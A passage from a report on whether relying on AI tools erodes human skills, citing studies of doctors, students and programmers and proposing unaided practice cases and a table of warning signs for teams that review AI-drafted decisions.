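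The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered the rate, although adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive, rather than less skilled, without their usual help.

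However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such software over time. It therefore remains unsettled whether experienced people lose skill.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss.

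In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers have to do. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but this comparison is weaker because they chose how to use it. The experiment tested newly learned skills, so it doesn't show what happens to someone with ten years of experience.

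This makes unaided practice most important for new staff and a sensible precaution for everyone else. Each reviewer could do two closed cases a week from the original documents, with AI tools switched off. The reviewer writes down a decision and the reason for it, then compares them with the known outcome and the AI's draft. If a case takes 18 minutes, two take as long as six reviews, so the employer should lower that week's review limit by six.

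Together, the six reviewers would complete about 48 cases a month. The share they get right each month is roughly as uncertain as the result for 40 seeded errors, so the team should judge the trend over six months or more. The team should ideally start before introducing a new AI tool, so that it has a baseline for comparison. New reviewers should do more unaided cases, perhaps one a day for the first few months. No study has established how many unaided cases are enough.

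### Which practice to change

A bad result can have more than one cause, so the team should rule out the simplest alternative before changing how people work:

| Warning sign | What to rule out first | Practice to change |
|---|---|---|
| The detection rate falls by 20 points or more | This month's seeded errors were harder | Lower the daily limit and give each case more time |
| Reviewers catch wrong statements but miss omissions | The original documents did not show what was missing | List the facts each draft must contain, and have reviewers note them before reading it |
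| Reviewers keep missing one kind of error | The rule itself is unclear | Practise on old cases with that error and add a specific check to the list |
| Most misses come late in a session | Harder cases arrive later | Shorten sessions and move breaks earlier |
| First verdicts match the AI's even when it is wrong | The reviewer and the AI share a blind spot | Hide the AI's answer properly and ask for first verdicts on fewer cases |
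| Written reasons could fit any case | The form asks for too little detail | Ask for reasons on fewer cases, and have someone read and answer them |
| Reviewers reject many sound drafts | The test drafts contain accidental errors | Clarify the rules and stop blaming people for single misses |
| Second readers find the same errors as first readers and no others | The errors were all obvious ones | Keep both verdicts and the AI's answer hidden until the second reader has decided |
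| Time pressure rises while detection holds steady | A short-lived rush | Cut the volume now, before people start to skim |
| Tiredness rises sharply within sessions | People arrive tired for other reasons | Add breaks and work that involves no AI output |
| Reviewers report the same fault week after week | The supplier is already fixing it | Give reviewers the authority to stop that kind of draft |
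| People rarely discuss hard cases with anyone | They talk outside scheduled meetings | Protect time with colleagues and close the AI tools during it |
| Unaided work becomes slower or less accurate | The practice cases were harder | Schedule more cases without AI, starting with newer staff |
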